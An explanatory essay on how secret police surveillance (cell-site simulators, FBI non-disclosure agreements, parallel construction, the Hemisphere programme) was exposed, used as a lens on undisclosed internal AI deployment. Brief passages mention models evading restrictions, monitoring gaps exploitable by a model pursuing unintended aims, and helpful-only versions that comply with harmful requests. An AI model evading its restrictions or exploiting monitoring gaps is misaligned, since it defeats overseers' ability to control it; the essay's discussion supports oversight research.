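# How secret state surveillance tools were exposed, and what could reveal undisclosed AI use inside companies

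## What secret deployment means, for police tools and for AI models

Police forces and intelligence agencies have for years used surveillance tools without telling the public, the courts or their own legislatures. One such tool is the cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identity or location. Another is commercial spyware, software that companies sell to governments and that secretly takes data from a target's phone. A related question has since come up about artificial intelligence (AI) companies, which use their newest models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

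Undisclosed deployment means putting a working system to real use without the knowledge of people who have a legal right to know about it or would be likely to object. This excludes prototypes and laboratory tests. People with a legal right to know include judges who must approve a search and regulators with a duty to supervise. The general public often has no such right when a private company deploys a system, but would object if it knew.

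### What the operator hides, and from whom

Few deployments are secret in every respect. An operator may hide that a tool exists, what it can do, that it is in use, or how it fails, and may hide different things from the public, criminal defendants, judges, legislators, regulators or even the supplier. For example, a city council can approve the purchase of a tool, and a defendant in the same city can still go to prison without learning that officers used it.

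| What the operator hides | Effect when the operator is a police force | Effect when the operator is an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Legislators cannot write rules for the tool, and judges do not know to ask about it | Regulators do not know which models exist or whom to question |
| Capability | Judges cannot tell whether using the tool amounts to a search that needs a warrant | Regulators and the public cannot tell how far internal models have moved ahead of released ones |
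| Use | Defendants cannot challenge evidence whose origin they do not know | Outsiders cannot tell whether a model is helping to build its successor, or how much of its work a person checks |
| Failures | Defendants cannot argue that a result is unreliable | Outsiders cannot tell how often a model evades its restrictions |

Most entries in the police column are cell-site simulators. According to the Cato Institute, a US think tank, federal agencies and the manufacturer, the Harris Corporation, required police to conceal the devices' capabilities, uses and often their existence from citizens, legislators and courts. Here the supplier helped keep the secret, but a supplier can also be kept uninformed, as when a government buys spyware without telling the vendor whom it targets. An AI company that uses its own model has no outside seller, so there is no sales contract or invoice that might reveal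 the use.

Technology makes this kind of concealment easier. People usually notice when their house is searched, but Bloch-Wehba (2021) observes in *Visible Policing* that methods such as facial recognition and social media monitoring are often less visible to targets, judges and the public than their physical counterparts.

Secrets also differ in how much outsiders suspect. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, separates deep secrets from shallow ones, an idea he takes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. If an agency is withholding photographs of detainee abuse, they are a shallow secret when people know about the withholding and a deep one when nobody outside has any idea that the agency holds such material. Real cases lie somewhere between, depending on how many people know, who they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. The target of a secret can decide whether to search,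 complain or sue only if they have some idea that the secret exists. As Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) pointed out, it is also difficult to request government records that one does not know exist.

Pozen concludes that governments can justify many shallow secrets but far fewer deep ones. Depth is still an imperfect guide to wrongdoing because shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct by the state, as the legal scholar Condon stresses. Pozen wrote about governments, but Scheppele had developed the distinction for disputes between private parties, so it also applies fairly easily to companies. A model that only its builders know about is a deep secret. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report acknowledging an internal "Model 2" stronger than its Claude Mythos 5, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026).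 That made the model a shallow secret, since outsiders knew it existed but could not try it.

A secret system's failures can stay hidden even after the public learns that it exists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe employees' worries about models the public had never used. Outside readers learned that employees were afraid, but not what the models had done.

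### What companies do with unreleased models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, summarise a contract or interpret an experiment. An AI agent is a system built on such a model that carries out a complex task with some independence, taking many steps and using tools. An agent may run the code it has written, read the result and try again, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions leaves a person to act on the answer.

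Companies commonly use models internally before they release them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) finds signs of the same practice with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and adds that a company may use a model internally without ever releasing it.

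Stix and colleagues sort internal uses of AI by how much work staff hand over to the model. In the most limited use, an employee asks the model for help with a query. In the next, a team gives it part of a project and builds on the output. In the most extensive, the model acts as a virtual colleague that makes its own decisions on a project or on large segments of the company's work. The tasks include writing code, running experiments and producing the data on which the company trains later models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI generates about 90 per cent of the company's code, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). Anthropic reported in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that it made heavy internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, for coding, data generation and agent work, some of it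 without frequent human involvement.

Such models often have more freedom inside the company than a customer's copy would. Kwon and Casper list examples such as access to private code, permission to launch training runs and connections to other AI systems. They also point out that internal use comes before external use, so a model that speeds up research this year influences which products come later, and when.

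### Two definitions of internal deployment

Researchers disagree about where internal deployment begins and ends. Stix and colleagues define it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words and add that the system must already be doing useful work, which separates deployment from development. Pistillo collects variants of this definition, including Meta's, which covers models open only to Meta personnel, and one from Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, which also allows for a few outside experts.

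*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that does privileged tasks inside the developer, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. These include AI research and engineering, work on training data, model evaluation, safety research and the upkeep of core systems. A model can meet this definition even if customers can use it too. The paper argues that customer access makes no difference to most of the risks, because the same questions remain about how much autonomy the model has and who checks its work. It uses a separate term, "unreleased models", for those available only or almost only to the developer.

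Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test of these definitions because Anthropic announced it publicly but withheld it from general use. Anthropic first deployed the model internally, then gave a small set of outside customers access. Under a strict reading of the exclusive definition, the internal deployment ended when the first customer got access, even though Anthropic kept using the model. Acharya and Delaney's wording might cover the customers if they count as experts. Under Charnock and colleagues' definition, the internal deployment continued because the model was still writing code and generating data. Under either definition, the deployment was disclosed once Anthropic had described it publicly.

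A released model that staff run without its usual safeguards is harder to classify. Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, including harmful ones that the public version would refuse. Whether this version counts as exclusive to the developer depends on what "system" means. Stix and colleagues count prompts and attached databases as part of a system along with the model, so on their view a differently configured version can be a separate system, open only to staff. Someone who goes by the product name would say that the company released the model long ago. But names are a poor guide. In one system card, the document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic applied a safety result for Mythos 5 to Fable 5 "by extension", which suggests that the two names cover versions of one model.

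Charnock and colleagues avoid that puzzle, but their definition has a different gap. It covers a helpful-only model that designs training experiments, but not the same model if the company instead uses it to analyse its users' private behaviour or plan business strategy, both of which Kwon and Casper treat as high-stakes. Charnock and colleagues reply that a model kept exclusively in-house will very probably end up doing privileged work too. That may be right for the most capable models, but outsiders cannot easily check this prediction about companies' habits.

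The broadest definition of internal deployment is therefore the most useful: the use of an AI model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases the model. This includes many uses that nobody needs to worry about, such as an employee drafting emails with last year's chatbot. The term describes where a model is used, and whether the deployment is also undisclosed depends on who knows about it.

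### Good reasons for secrecy, and what they cover

Police have a good case for keeping some methods secret, because targets who understand a tool can evade it. Wexler (2025), in *Law Enforcement Privilege*, gives the example of an FBI hacking tool that identified computers visiting websites devoted to child sexual abuse material. After someone leaked the tool to Reddit, a fix for the flaw it exploited made it useless within twelve hours. Manes (2020), in *Secrecy & Evasion in Police Surveillance Technology*, accepts that the fear of evasion is the main argument for police secrecy in the United States, but contends that current law allows far more secrecy than that fear justifies.

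AI companies worry more about rivals and attackers. Charnock and colleagues concede that details of how a company divides its computing capacity could reveal its research strategy, and that a precise account of its monitoring could reveal gaps to an intruder or to a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic said it redacted parts of its Mythos Preview report because the text would either increase the risk of misuse or expose commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. It showed the full text to an internal review team, promised it to some outside reviewers, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

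Companies also have a less respectable reason for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to disclose anything that would reveal weak safeguards or attract a regulator's attention. Outsiders can't tell from the silence alone whether a company is protecting a security system or its reputation.

A company can also have a reason to withhold a tool without having a reason to conceal it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because the model was good at finding security flaws. The danger that attackers would exploit it justified limiting access but did not require Anthropic to hide the model's existence, which it made public.

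Hiding how a police tool works has very different effects from hiding that anyone used it. The law enforcement privilege, a rule of evidence in US courts, lets police and prosecutors rely on the results of a method while withholding how it works. Wexler found the privilege in more than 1,100 federal opinions over roughly forty years and thinks it badly needs limits, partly because secret methods may be less reliable than officers realise. Still, a defendant who meets a claim of privilege knows there is something to contest, and a judge rules on it. In parallel construction, investigators gather the same evidence again by another route so that they need not reveal the secret source. The defendant then sees an ordinary investigation and does not know there is a secret source to challenge.

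Even limited disclosure can change how people behave. A suspect who learns only that police can locate phones may leave the phone at home, and news that a company has shifted computing capacity to internal models could push its competitors to do the same. But there are options between total silence and full publication. Manes would have police publish information about novel technologies for public comment. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a general summary and giving regulators or trusted reviewers the sensitive details. Both proposals would turn a deep secret into a shallow one while keeping much of the method confidential.

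### Detecting, compelling and verifying

A disclosure mechanism is any rule, institution or method by which outsiders learn of a hidden use, whether or not the operator wants to report it. It can do three separate jobs: detect that a hidden use exists, compel the operator to hand over information, and verify that what the operator says is true and complete.

A mechanism that is good at revealing a secret programme may be useless for verifying its details, and vice versa. A court can order a police force to produce documents about a device if a lawyer knows enough to ask for them. An anonymous leak can reveal a programme nobody suspected, but the public may have no way to check the details.

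Problems with products on the market largely come to light without official investigation, because customers report them, researchers run tests, journalists write about the products and rivals examine them. Kwon and Casper note that internal deployment produces none of these signals. They give the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 that would let regulators demand code, data and the models themselves. These powers are strong, but officials would already have to know which company to investigate. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, since oversight requires information that only oversight could compel companies to disclose.

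Even when a company reports, its claims are hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside has access to them. But they think the incentive to mislead is weak, because published safety commitments create a written record that regulators can later hold against the company. That deterrent works only if someone eventually discovers the truth. Direct access gives better evidence. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examine their most capable internal models. METR could check the companies' claims about the models it received, but it depended on the companies to identify their most capable ones.

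## Court proceedings: how police hid cell-site simulators and how defendants found them

A criminal court has stronger powers than an outside evaluator such as METR, because a judge can order the police to produce documents and a defence lawyer can question officers under oath. Yet US federal agencies used cell-site simulators from at least the mid-1990s, according to Brookings' *ICE acquisition of surveillance technologies accelerates the loss of public trust* (2026), and defendants only began to uncover them around 2010. Police forces had signed agreements that kept the devices secret from both judges and the public.

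### How a simulator finds a phone

A phone that is switched on constantly searches for nearby masts, even when nobody is making a call. A cell-site simulator poses as part of the phone's network, so the phone connects to it and transmits its identifying number. In *State of Maryland v. Robert L. Copes, Jr*, the ruling in a Baltimore murder case, McDonald (2017) called the device "basically, an undercover cell tower".

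Police use simulators to find known phones and to identify unknown ones. To find a phone whose identifying number they have, officers enter the number and follow the signal. John Haley, a Baltimore detective, testified that his device's display looked like a clock face, which showed the phone's direction as an hour and its signal strength as a number. Officers may start with a unit in a vehicle and finish on foot with a handheld one. To identify an unknown phone, they record every phone at several places the suspect visits and look for one that appears at all of them. This Week in Security's *U.S. judge denied feds a month-long warrant to snoop on the phones* (2026) describes this method as casting a digital net.

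Both methods collect numbers from bystanders' phones, because the device cannot identify the target until nearby phones have sent their numbers. Another Baltimore detective, Emmanuel Cabreja, said the device had a range of about a city block and registered phones on the same network as the target. McDonald noted that the simulator in the Copes case did not stay connected to phones that did not match. That limits what it collects from bystanders, but a phone must still send its number before the device can reject it.

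Some simulators can also intercept calls or messages. The Baltimore detectives testified that theirs could not, but outsiders had trouble checking such statements. Gillum and Linderman (2015) reported in *Baltimore police often surveil cellphones amid U.S. secrecy* that police regularly censored the documents they released about the devices.

### Agreements with the FBI and the manufacturer

The concealment began before a police force owned a simulator. The Harris Corporation made the best-known models, including the Stingray, whose name many people use for all simulators. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US radio transmitters, had to authorise Harris's equipment. MuckRock's *Before they could track cell phone data* found, from a copy of the paperwork released by police in Tacoma, Washington, that Harris told the FBI when a local force asked to buy a device.

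The FBI then required the force to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). In *Acquisition of Wireless Collection Equipment/Technology and Non-Disclosure Obligations* (2012), a letter to the sheriff's office of Erie County, New York, the FBI attributed this requirement to conditions that the FCC had placed on Harris's authorisation. The FCC denied requiring any such agreement, according to MuckRock's *Feds can't agree on StingRay NDA*, and neither agency would comment on the contradiction. It's therefore unclear which part of the government decided that local police should keep this secret.

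In the Erie County agreement, which had eleven conditions, the sheriff's office promised not to publicise that it had acquired or used the equipment, and not to give other agencies technical information about it without the FBI's written approval. It also promised to notify the FBI immediately of any public-records request, any inquiry from legislators and any demand in discovery (the stage at which one side of a case must hand evidence to the other), so that the FBI could try to prevent disclosure. MuckRock's *Law enforcement divided over releasing StingRay docs* describes a similar requirement in Charlotte, North Carolina, where a city attorney told a reporter that the city had to consult the FBI before releasing certain information.

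The strictest terms concerned the courts. The sheriff's office could not disclose any information about the equipment in warrant applications, discovery or testimony without the FBI's written approval, even if a court ordered it to. If the FBI asked, the office would seek to have a case dismissed rather than disclose the information. A sheriff does not control prosecutions, so the FBI expected the office to name the relevant prosecutors so that they could be included in the agreement. Baltimore's chief prosecutor, the State's Attorney, was a party to a similar agreement from 2011.

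The arrangement was workable because of one exception, which let police use the "evidentiary results" of the equipment. MuckRock's *Full disclosure at last* explains that an officer could tell a court that a person was in a particular building but leave out the technique used to locate them.

Some police forces also promised the manufacturer secrecy. In *State v. Thomas*, a case from Tallahassee, Florida, police tracked a stolen phone to a suspect's apartment, forced their way in and arrested the suspect. They had no warrant to use the cell-site simulator or enter the apartment. The Florida branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said this was apparently because they had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the device's supplier and thought it barred them from telling even a judge.

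### Applications that described an older tool

When police did ask a judge for permission to use a cell-site simulator, they often described it as a pen register or a trap-and-trace device. A pen register records the numbers that a phone dials, and a trap-and-trace device records the numbers that call it. In 1979 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require a warrant for a pen register, because callers already share the numbers they dial with the phone company. To get an order under the federal pen-register statute, an official only has to certify that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation, which is a much lower standard than the probable cause required for a warrant.

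In May 2014 a Baltimore detective, Michael Spinnato, applied for such an order to find Kerron Andrews, whom police suspected of shooting three people. His application covered a pen register, a trap-and-trace device and a "Cellular Tracking Device". He certified that police would learn the phone's location from the numbers it dialled or received. But a simulator locates a phone by forcing it to transmit and measuring the signal. The judge's order allowed police to "initiate a signal" to locate the phone, but did not explain that they would use a fake mast or that the signal would pass through the walls of people's homes.

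Not every such application was necessarily a trick. McDonald pointed out that no Maryland statute then dealt specifically with simulators, that many agencies, including the US Department of Justice, adapted the pen-register procedure, and that lawyers for the Baltimore police and prosecutors had approved the practice. The detectives in the Copes case had also summarised their murder investigation for the judge. But the lack of a suitable procedure does not explain why police did not plainly describe the device. Leahy (2016), in *State of Maryland v. Kerron Andrews*, concluded that the FBI agreement appeared to be why police had sought a pen-register order instead of a warrant.

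The records police kept afterwards were no clearer. Tallahassee police later released the full files of eleven investigations in which they had used simulators, and the ACLU of Florida found no mention of the device in any of them. In one file, police attributed a phone's location to "confidential intelligence". In Sarasota, also in Florida, police kept their applications and the resulting court orders at the police station instead of leaving them with the court, so a lawyer searching the court's files would not have found them. When the ACLU asked for these records, the US Marshals Service took them away (ACLU, 2014).

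### Parallel construction

If a file uses a vague phrase, a careful lawyer might notice that something is missing. Parallel construction makes the omission harder to notice. Investigators gather the evidence again by a second route, and the defendant receives a complete and accurate account of that route, with no sign of the first.

The best-known example comes from the Special Operations Division, a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that passes tips to police and federal agents. Reuters reported in August 2013 that the tips came from sources such as intelligence intercepts, wiretaps, informants and a large database of phone records. According to training documents, agents were to leave the unit out of their reports, affidavits and testimony, and use normal investigative techniques to recreate its information. A former agent said the unit would tell agents to look for a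 certain vehicle at a certain place and time. They would have state police find a reason to stop it and search it with a drug dog, and in court the case would begin with the traffic stop.

DEA officials told Reuters that the practice was legal and that agents used it almost daily. Police have long protected informants, but a judge usually knows when a case rests on one. Under this practice, even the prosecutor and the judge might not know about the first source, although the second set of evidence may be sound. A defendant had almost no chance of discovering the practice through an individual case. Reporters learned of it from documents and from people who had worked with the unit.

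The FBI has set similar terms for simulators. In a May 2020 email about giving technical help to another agency, which the ACLU obtained through a lawsuit, the FBI said that information from the equipment was "FOR LEAD PURPOSES ONLY" and could not be used as primary evidence in affidavits, hearings or trials. The agency had to confirm the target's location by independent methods that would be admissible at trial. There is good reason to require corroboration, since it can catch mistakes, but combined with the ban on using the original result as evidence, it also means that a court might never learn about the simulator.

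### From Rigmaiden's case file to the Erie County agreement

Daniel Rigmaiden was one of the first defendants to work out that investigators had used a cell-site simulator to find him. Federal agents arrested him in California in 2008 for filing fraudulent tax returns in other people's names. He had hidden his identity carefully and could not see how they had found his apartment, but he knew that his laptop connected to the internet through a mobile broadband card. He chose to represent himself and spent years in custody reading thousands of pages of his case file. In the investigators' notes he found the word "StingRay", which he matched to Harris's sales material and other public documents. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on the dispute in 2011, and the government conceded that it had used a simulator. But the judge refused to exclude the evidence, and in 2014 Rigmaiden pleaded guilty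 in return for a sentence of time served.

His success depended on technical knowledge, a lot of time and a word that somebody had failed to remove, and few defendants have all three.

In the Thomas case, the defence lawyer asked how police had traced the phone. The government refused to answer until a judge ordered it to, and the judge then closed the courtroom and sealed the transcript. The wider practice became public on appeal, when two judges mentioned at the hearing that Tallahassee police had used simulators 200 times by 2010 and had not disclosed this to a judge to get a warrant. The ACLU then asked the trial court to unseal the transcript. The FBI had asked the local prosecutor to keep it secret, even though the investigation was purely local. The judge released the full transcript.

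The ACLU's *VICTORY* describes the transcript, in which the detective testified that the device evaluated "all the handsets in the area" and made phones transmit at full power, which drained their batteries faster. Officers first drove around to find the right apartment complex, then carried a handheld unit to every door and window until they found the right apartment.

The text of the FBI agreement became public in parts. In October 2013 the FBI gave the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that had sued for it, a template with three of its six pages missing. An FBI official quoted parts of the agreement in an affidavit in Arizona in April 2014. Tacoma's copy followed in September, and by the end of the year a copy from Minnesota showed that the agreement had eleven conditions, six of which were readable. Because the FBI used nearly the same wording for each police agency,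 a passage that one agency blacked out could appear in another's copy.

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) obtained the agreement's complete text by suing the Erie County sheriff. In March 2015 Judge Patrick NeMoyer ruled that the sheriff's office had no reasonable basis for withholding the records, which included the agreement, purchase orders and summary reports of each use. He said the FBI's instructions were to conceal "the existence, technological capabilities, or uses of the device" from the public.

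### Baltimore and the Andrews ruling

At a Baltimore hearing in November 2014, Haley refused to answer a defence lawyer's questions and cited the FBI agreement. "You don't have a nondisclosure agreement with the court," Judge Barry Williams told him, and ordered him to answer. The prosecutors withdrew the evidence instead, which helped the defendant but meant that nobody in the courtroom learned how the device worked.

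On 8 April 2015, the day after Erie County released its records, Cabreja testified in a carjacking and robbery case in which his team had traced a stolen phone to a group home. Joshua Insley, a defence lawyer, asked whether the agreement instructed him to withhold evidence from the prosecutor and the court, even if ordered to produce it, and Cabreja said yes. He had ignored a subpoena, received the day before, to bring the simulator to court. He estimated that his department had used simulators about 4,300 times since 2007, and that he had used them himself 600 to 800 times in the previous two years. He also testified that the FBI had coached him on what to say, according to The Century Foundation's *What's Behind the FBI's Obsessive Stingray Secrecy*.

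The Andrews case was moving through the same courthouse. On the day of Andrews's arrest, his phone company gave police coordinates accurate only to within 200 to 1,600 metres, which led them to a group of 30 to 35 apartments. Haley then used a Hailstorm, a later Harris model, to pick out one of them. Officers found Andrews sitting on a couch with the phone in his pocket. They then got a search warrant for the apartment and found a gun in the cushions.

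The prosecution's first disclosures, in July 2014, did not explain how police had located him. In November his lawyer asked for all the evidence of how they had done so, and in January 2015 the prosecution replied that it did not have the information. In May, a year and a day after the arrest, the prosecutor wrote in an email that she understood police had used a Stingray. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the police had apparently not told her either, even though her office had been a party to the agreement since 2011.

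Under questioning that June, Haley explained the device in detail. The trial judge excluded the gun, and in March 2016 a Maryland appeals court upheld that decision. It held that police needed a warrant to use a simulator, or an order that met the same constitutional standard, unless one of the usual exceptions applied. EFF knew of no earlier appellate decision that required a warrant for a simulator. Leahy also criticised the FBI agreement, because a court cannot judge whether a search is reasonable without knowing how the device works and what it can collect. Campbell Law Observer's *Cell Site Simulators Meet the Fourth Amendment* reports that prosecutors dropped the charges and Andrews sued the police.

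A year later, in the Copes case, Maryland's highest court declined to decide whether using a simulator counts as a search. It allowed the evidence because the detectives had acted in good faith on a judge's order. Three of the seven judges dissented. Exposing a secret tool does not necessarily keep its results out of a trial, as Rigmaiden had also found.

### Recorded uses and warrants

The court cases and the records that followed from them give figures for four police forces.

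| Police force and period | Uses | Court approval |
|---|---|---|
| Tallahassee, 2007–2010 | About 200 or more | No warrant application that disclosed the device (ACLU of Florida) |
| Erie County, May 2010–October 2014 | At least 47 | No warrants; one pen-register order |
| Rochester, New York, January 2012–May 2015 | 13 | Six warrants and three lower-level court orders; four uses with neither |
| Baltimore, 2007–April 2015 | About 4,300 | Court orders, by one detective's account; number of warrants unknown |

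The totals for Tallahassee and Baltimore are detectives' estimates. NYCLU's *Stingrays* took the Erie County and Rochester figures from documents, so those are more reliable if officers recorded every use. The Erie County sheriff had told legislators that the device was subject to "judicial review", but the records showed 47 uses and only one court order. Another Baltimore detective, Michael Dressel, testified that police had obtained court orders for the 4,300 uses and had also used the devices without orders an unrecorded number of times, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Andrews case shows that judges might learn little from the orders they signed.

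Police in Rochester had also signed an FBI agreement, yet they obtained a warrant for almost half of their uses of simulators. They had no court approval for four uses, and in three of those they relied on the consent of someone who was cooperating with them. The agreement evidently did not prevent police from seeking warrants, although it did restrict what they could tell the judge. The New York State Police disclosed less than any of these forces. They had spent more than $640,000 on simulators and told NYCLU that they had no records of how many investigations had involved one.

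### The FBI's defence

In its letter to Erie County, the FBI argued that if the public knew about the equipment, suspects would take countermeasures, which could endanger officers and make the technology "essentially useless" for future investigations. Fear of evasion justifies some secrecy, but this prediction has not held up well. Courts and newspapers have discussed these devices openly for more than a decade, and police in New Mexico, New York and Texas have still bought vans equipped with them. Techdirt's *Court Shuts Down Federal Officers Who Wanted To Run A Stingray Device* (2026) describes a decline in use, but attributes it to changes in phone technology and above all to warrant requirements, not to suspects who had read about the device.

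The FBI offered a different defence in May 2015, when its spokesman, Christopher Allen, told *The Washington Post* that the agreements protected only sensitive details of how simulators worked and did not prevent police from disclosing that they had used one. Allen added that the FBI would ask for a case to be dismissed only as a "last resort" and had never done so.

In HeraldNet's *FBI clarifies rules on cellphone-tracking devices* (2015), John Sawicki, a defence lawyer who had represented several people tracked with simulators in Tallahassee, called the FBI's statement "a little disingenuous" because the bureau had made officers sign an agreement that forbade them to discuss the technology at trial. Nathan Wessler of the ACLU welcomed the clarification but said it rang hollow after the press had exposed so much. Techdirt's *FBI Says It Has No Idea Why Law Enforcement Agencies Are Following*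 (2015) compared the statement with the text of an agreement.

The text supports the critics, because the Erie County sheriff's office had promised not to publicise its "acquisition or use" of the equipment and to tell courts nothing about it beyond the results. An officer would have had little reason to think he could mention the device on the witness stand. If the FBI coached Cabreja, it also had at least some idea of how local police were handling such questions.

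Allen's claim about dismissals may well be true, but the clause could influence prosecutors even if the FBI never invoked it. In one Tallahassee case, a man who had robbed someone with a BB gun faced a felony charge and four years in prison. After his lawyer discovered that police had used a Stingray, prosecutors offered a misdemeanour with six months' probation, according to KSL's *FBI lets suspects go to protect 'Stingray' secrets*.

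### Federal policy and immigration enforcement since 2015

In September 2015 the Justice Department announced that its agents would routinely need a warrant to use a simulator, with exceptions such as emergencies. The Department of Homeland Security adopted the same policy. Brookings stresses that both departments chose this policy and can change or disregard it. As of May 2026, Congress had passed no law on the matter, and neither the Supreme Court nor any federal appeals court had decided whether the Constitution requires a warrant. Some states have gone further. Washington began requiring warrants in 2015 and told police to describe the type of device in their applications, and California also requires a warrant, according to Kim's survey of state legislation.

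Some secrecy agreements remained. Harris, by then called L3Harris, stopped selling simulators to local police, who turned to devices made by a Canadian company, Octasic. In 2021 the ACLU asked the FBI for recent agreements, and the FBI would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. It agreed to release records only after the ACLU appealed and sued. In the records from after 2018, the ACLU found no sign that the FBI still imposed agreements on police forces that bought their own devices, but it found that agencies borrowing the FBI's devices still had to accept secrecy terms, including the 2020 rule on leads.

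In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported a problem that defendants had not exposed. The Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not always obtained the pen-register orders that federal law requires in addition to a warrant, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2023). The failures involved emergencies, and HSToday adds that agents had obtained the search warrants they needed in the cases under review. This failing is much less serious than the one in Erie County, but a court could easily miss it, because a judge has no reason to notice that agents did not apply for an order.

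ICE had acquired simulators by 2008, but in 2017 Wessler said that a Michigan case was the first he knew of in which agents had used one for immigration enforcement, according to The Intercept's *Feds Used Secretive Phone Tracking Tool to Hunt Down Undocumented Immigrant* (2017). ICE may have used simulators for this purpose throughout those at least nine years, but if it did, outside specialists could not tell. In 2025 Forbes reported on an unsealed warrant in which ICE had turned to a simulator to look for a man in Utah who had been ordered to leave the country. By 2026 ICE had bought vans equipped with the devices, and Brookings cited reports that it may also have used simulators at protests.

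When agents openly apply to use a simulator, a judge can object, as happened in Akron, Ohio. On 15 June 2026, federal agents asked a magistrate judge for permission to run a simulator for up to 30 days, 24 hours a day, at five places connected with a suspect whose phone they wanted to identify. The places were close to a university, a hospital, shops and restaurants. The judge refused the warrant as too broad, noting that the agents had not stated the area the device would cover or estimated how many people it would affect. The Baltimore judge who signed the order for Andrews's phone in 2014 had no chance to raise such objections. Much of the Akron record remains sealed, the judge did not name the agency, and nobody outside the government knows how many similar applications other judges have granted.

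### Uses that never reach a contested case

A court can expose a hidden tool only if police arrest someone, prosecutors bring charges, and the defendant contests them. The defendant's lawyer must then suspect that something is missing and ask about it, and the judge must insist on an answer. Even late in a case, prosecutors can avoid disclosure by offering a generous plea bargain or withdrawing the evidence, which also prevents a ruling that might help the next defendant. In 2016 a federal appeals court declined to decide whether using a cell-site simulator is a search. Its chief judge, Diane Wood, complained in dissent that the judges knew "very little about the device", mostly because the government had refused to provide information about it.

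Many uses of cell-site simulators never come up in a criminal case. When police search an area and arrest nobody, there is no defendant to ask questions, and a person whom ICE deports may never have a criminal trial. Bystanders are in the weakest position because they receive no notice, although researchers have built devices that look for fake phone masts. Defendants face the same problem when they do not know that police identified them by face recognition, or that evidence against them came from National Security Agency surveillance.

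The contested cases are therefore a poor sample for estimating how often police use a tool, or how often they use it lawfully. They are valuable because they produce good evidence once somebody does ask. Haley had to explain under oath what his device collected, and a lawyer could press him when an answer made no sense. Cabreja's testimony in a case about a stolen phone also provided the estimate of 4,300 uses across the city.

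## Public records, contracts and usage logs

A criminal case usually exposes a police tool only when the defendant contests the evidence. But police forces and government agencies create records of their tools even without a case, because they sign contracts, pay invoices, train staff and, with newer systems, log every search. In the United States, anyone can request these records from federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act and from state and local bodies under state laws. Such requests helped expose the FBI's agreements on cell-site simulators and have also revealed tools that no court had examined.

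### Hemisphere

Drew Hendricks, a peace activist in Washington State, sent records requests to West Coast police agencies while helping people who had sued over an Army analyst's alleged infiltration of antiwar groups. The records he received included 27 training slides about an unrelated programme, the Hemisphere Project, through which the government paid AT&T to search its call records for drug investigators. *Drug Agents Use Vast Phone Trove, Eclipsing N.S.A.’s* (Shane and Moynihan, 2013) reported the find in *The New York Times*. A search of a news database found no earlier mention of Hemisphere in the press or congressional hearings, although the programme had been running since 2007.

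According to the slides, AT&T added about four billion call records a day to a database that went back to 1987. One call can produce several records, so the number of calls was probably lower. The database covered every call that passed through an AT&T switch, including calls by other companies' customers, and contained some information about callers' locations.

To use Hemisphere, an investigator submitted a phone number with an administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval. An AT&T analyst then searched the database. If a suspect had thrown away a phone, the analyst could look for a new number with a similar calling pattern. The investigator would send a second subpoena to the new phone's provider and mention only the second one in reports, affidavits and testimony. This is a form of parallel construction that EFF calls "parallel subpoenaing". According to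 one slide, users had instructions to "never refer to Hemisphere in any official document", so defendants had little chance of finding it in their case files.

The Justice Department replied that subpoenas for drug dealers' phone records were routine and that AT&T, not the government, held the data. This reasonably answered the comparison with the National Security Agency (NSA), which stored call records itself. But in its reply, the department did not explain why courts should not know where a lead came from.

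The slides were training material, so they described what Hemisphere could do but not whether government lawyers thought it was legal. That took much longer to emerge. EFF sued the DEA and California's attorney general in 2015 and had obtained hundreds of pages by the time it closed the federal case in late 2018. A separate lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) showed that the FBI and the US border agency also used the database.

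The fullest account is in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019). Its first public version left out much of the material on Hemisphere, which the inspector general released only in March 2025, after questions from congressional committees. The DEA had been the largest user of Hemisphere, followed closely by the Department of Homeland Security.

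The newly released pages describe unresolved legal doubts. In August 2007 a DEA supervisor asked the agency's lawyers to confirm that they had approved the programme. The lawyers asked for more details about the geographic information it supplied on mobile phones. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone answered. The FBI suspended its use of the programme in 2010 over legal concerns and resumed in 2011 with restrictions. In January 2013 a DEA lawyer drafted a memorandum suggesting that it might be prudent not to obtain some of this information by subpoena. The agency never finalised the memorandum and continued as before.

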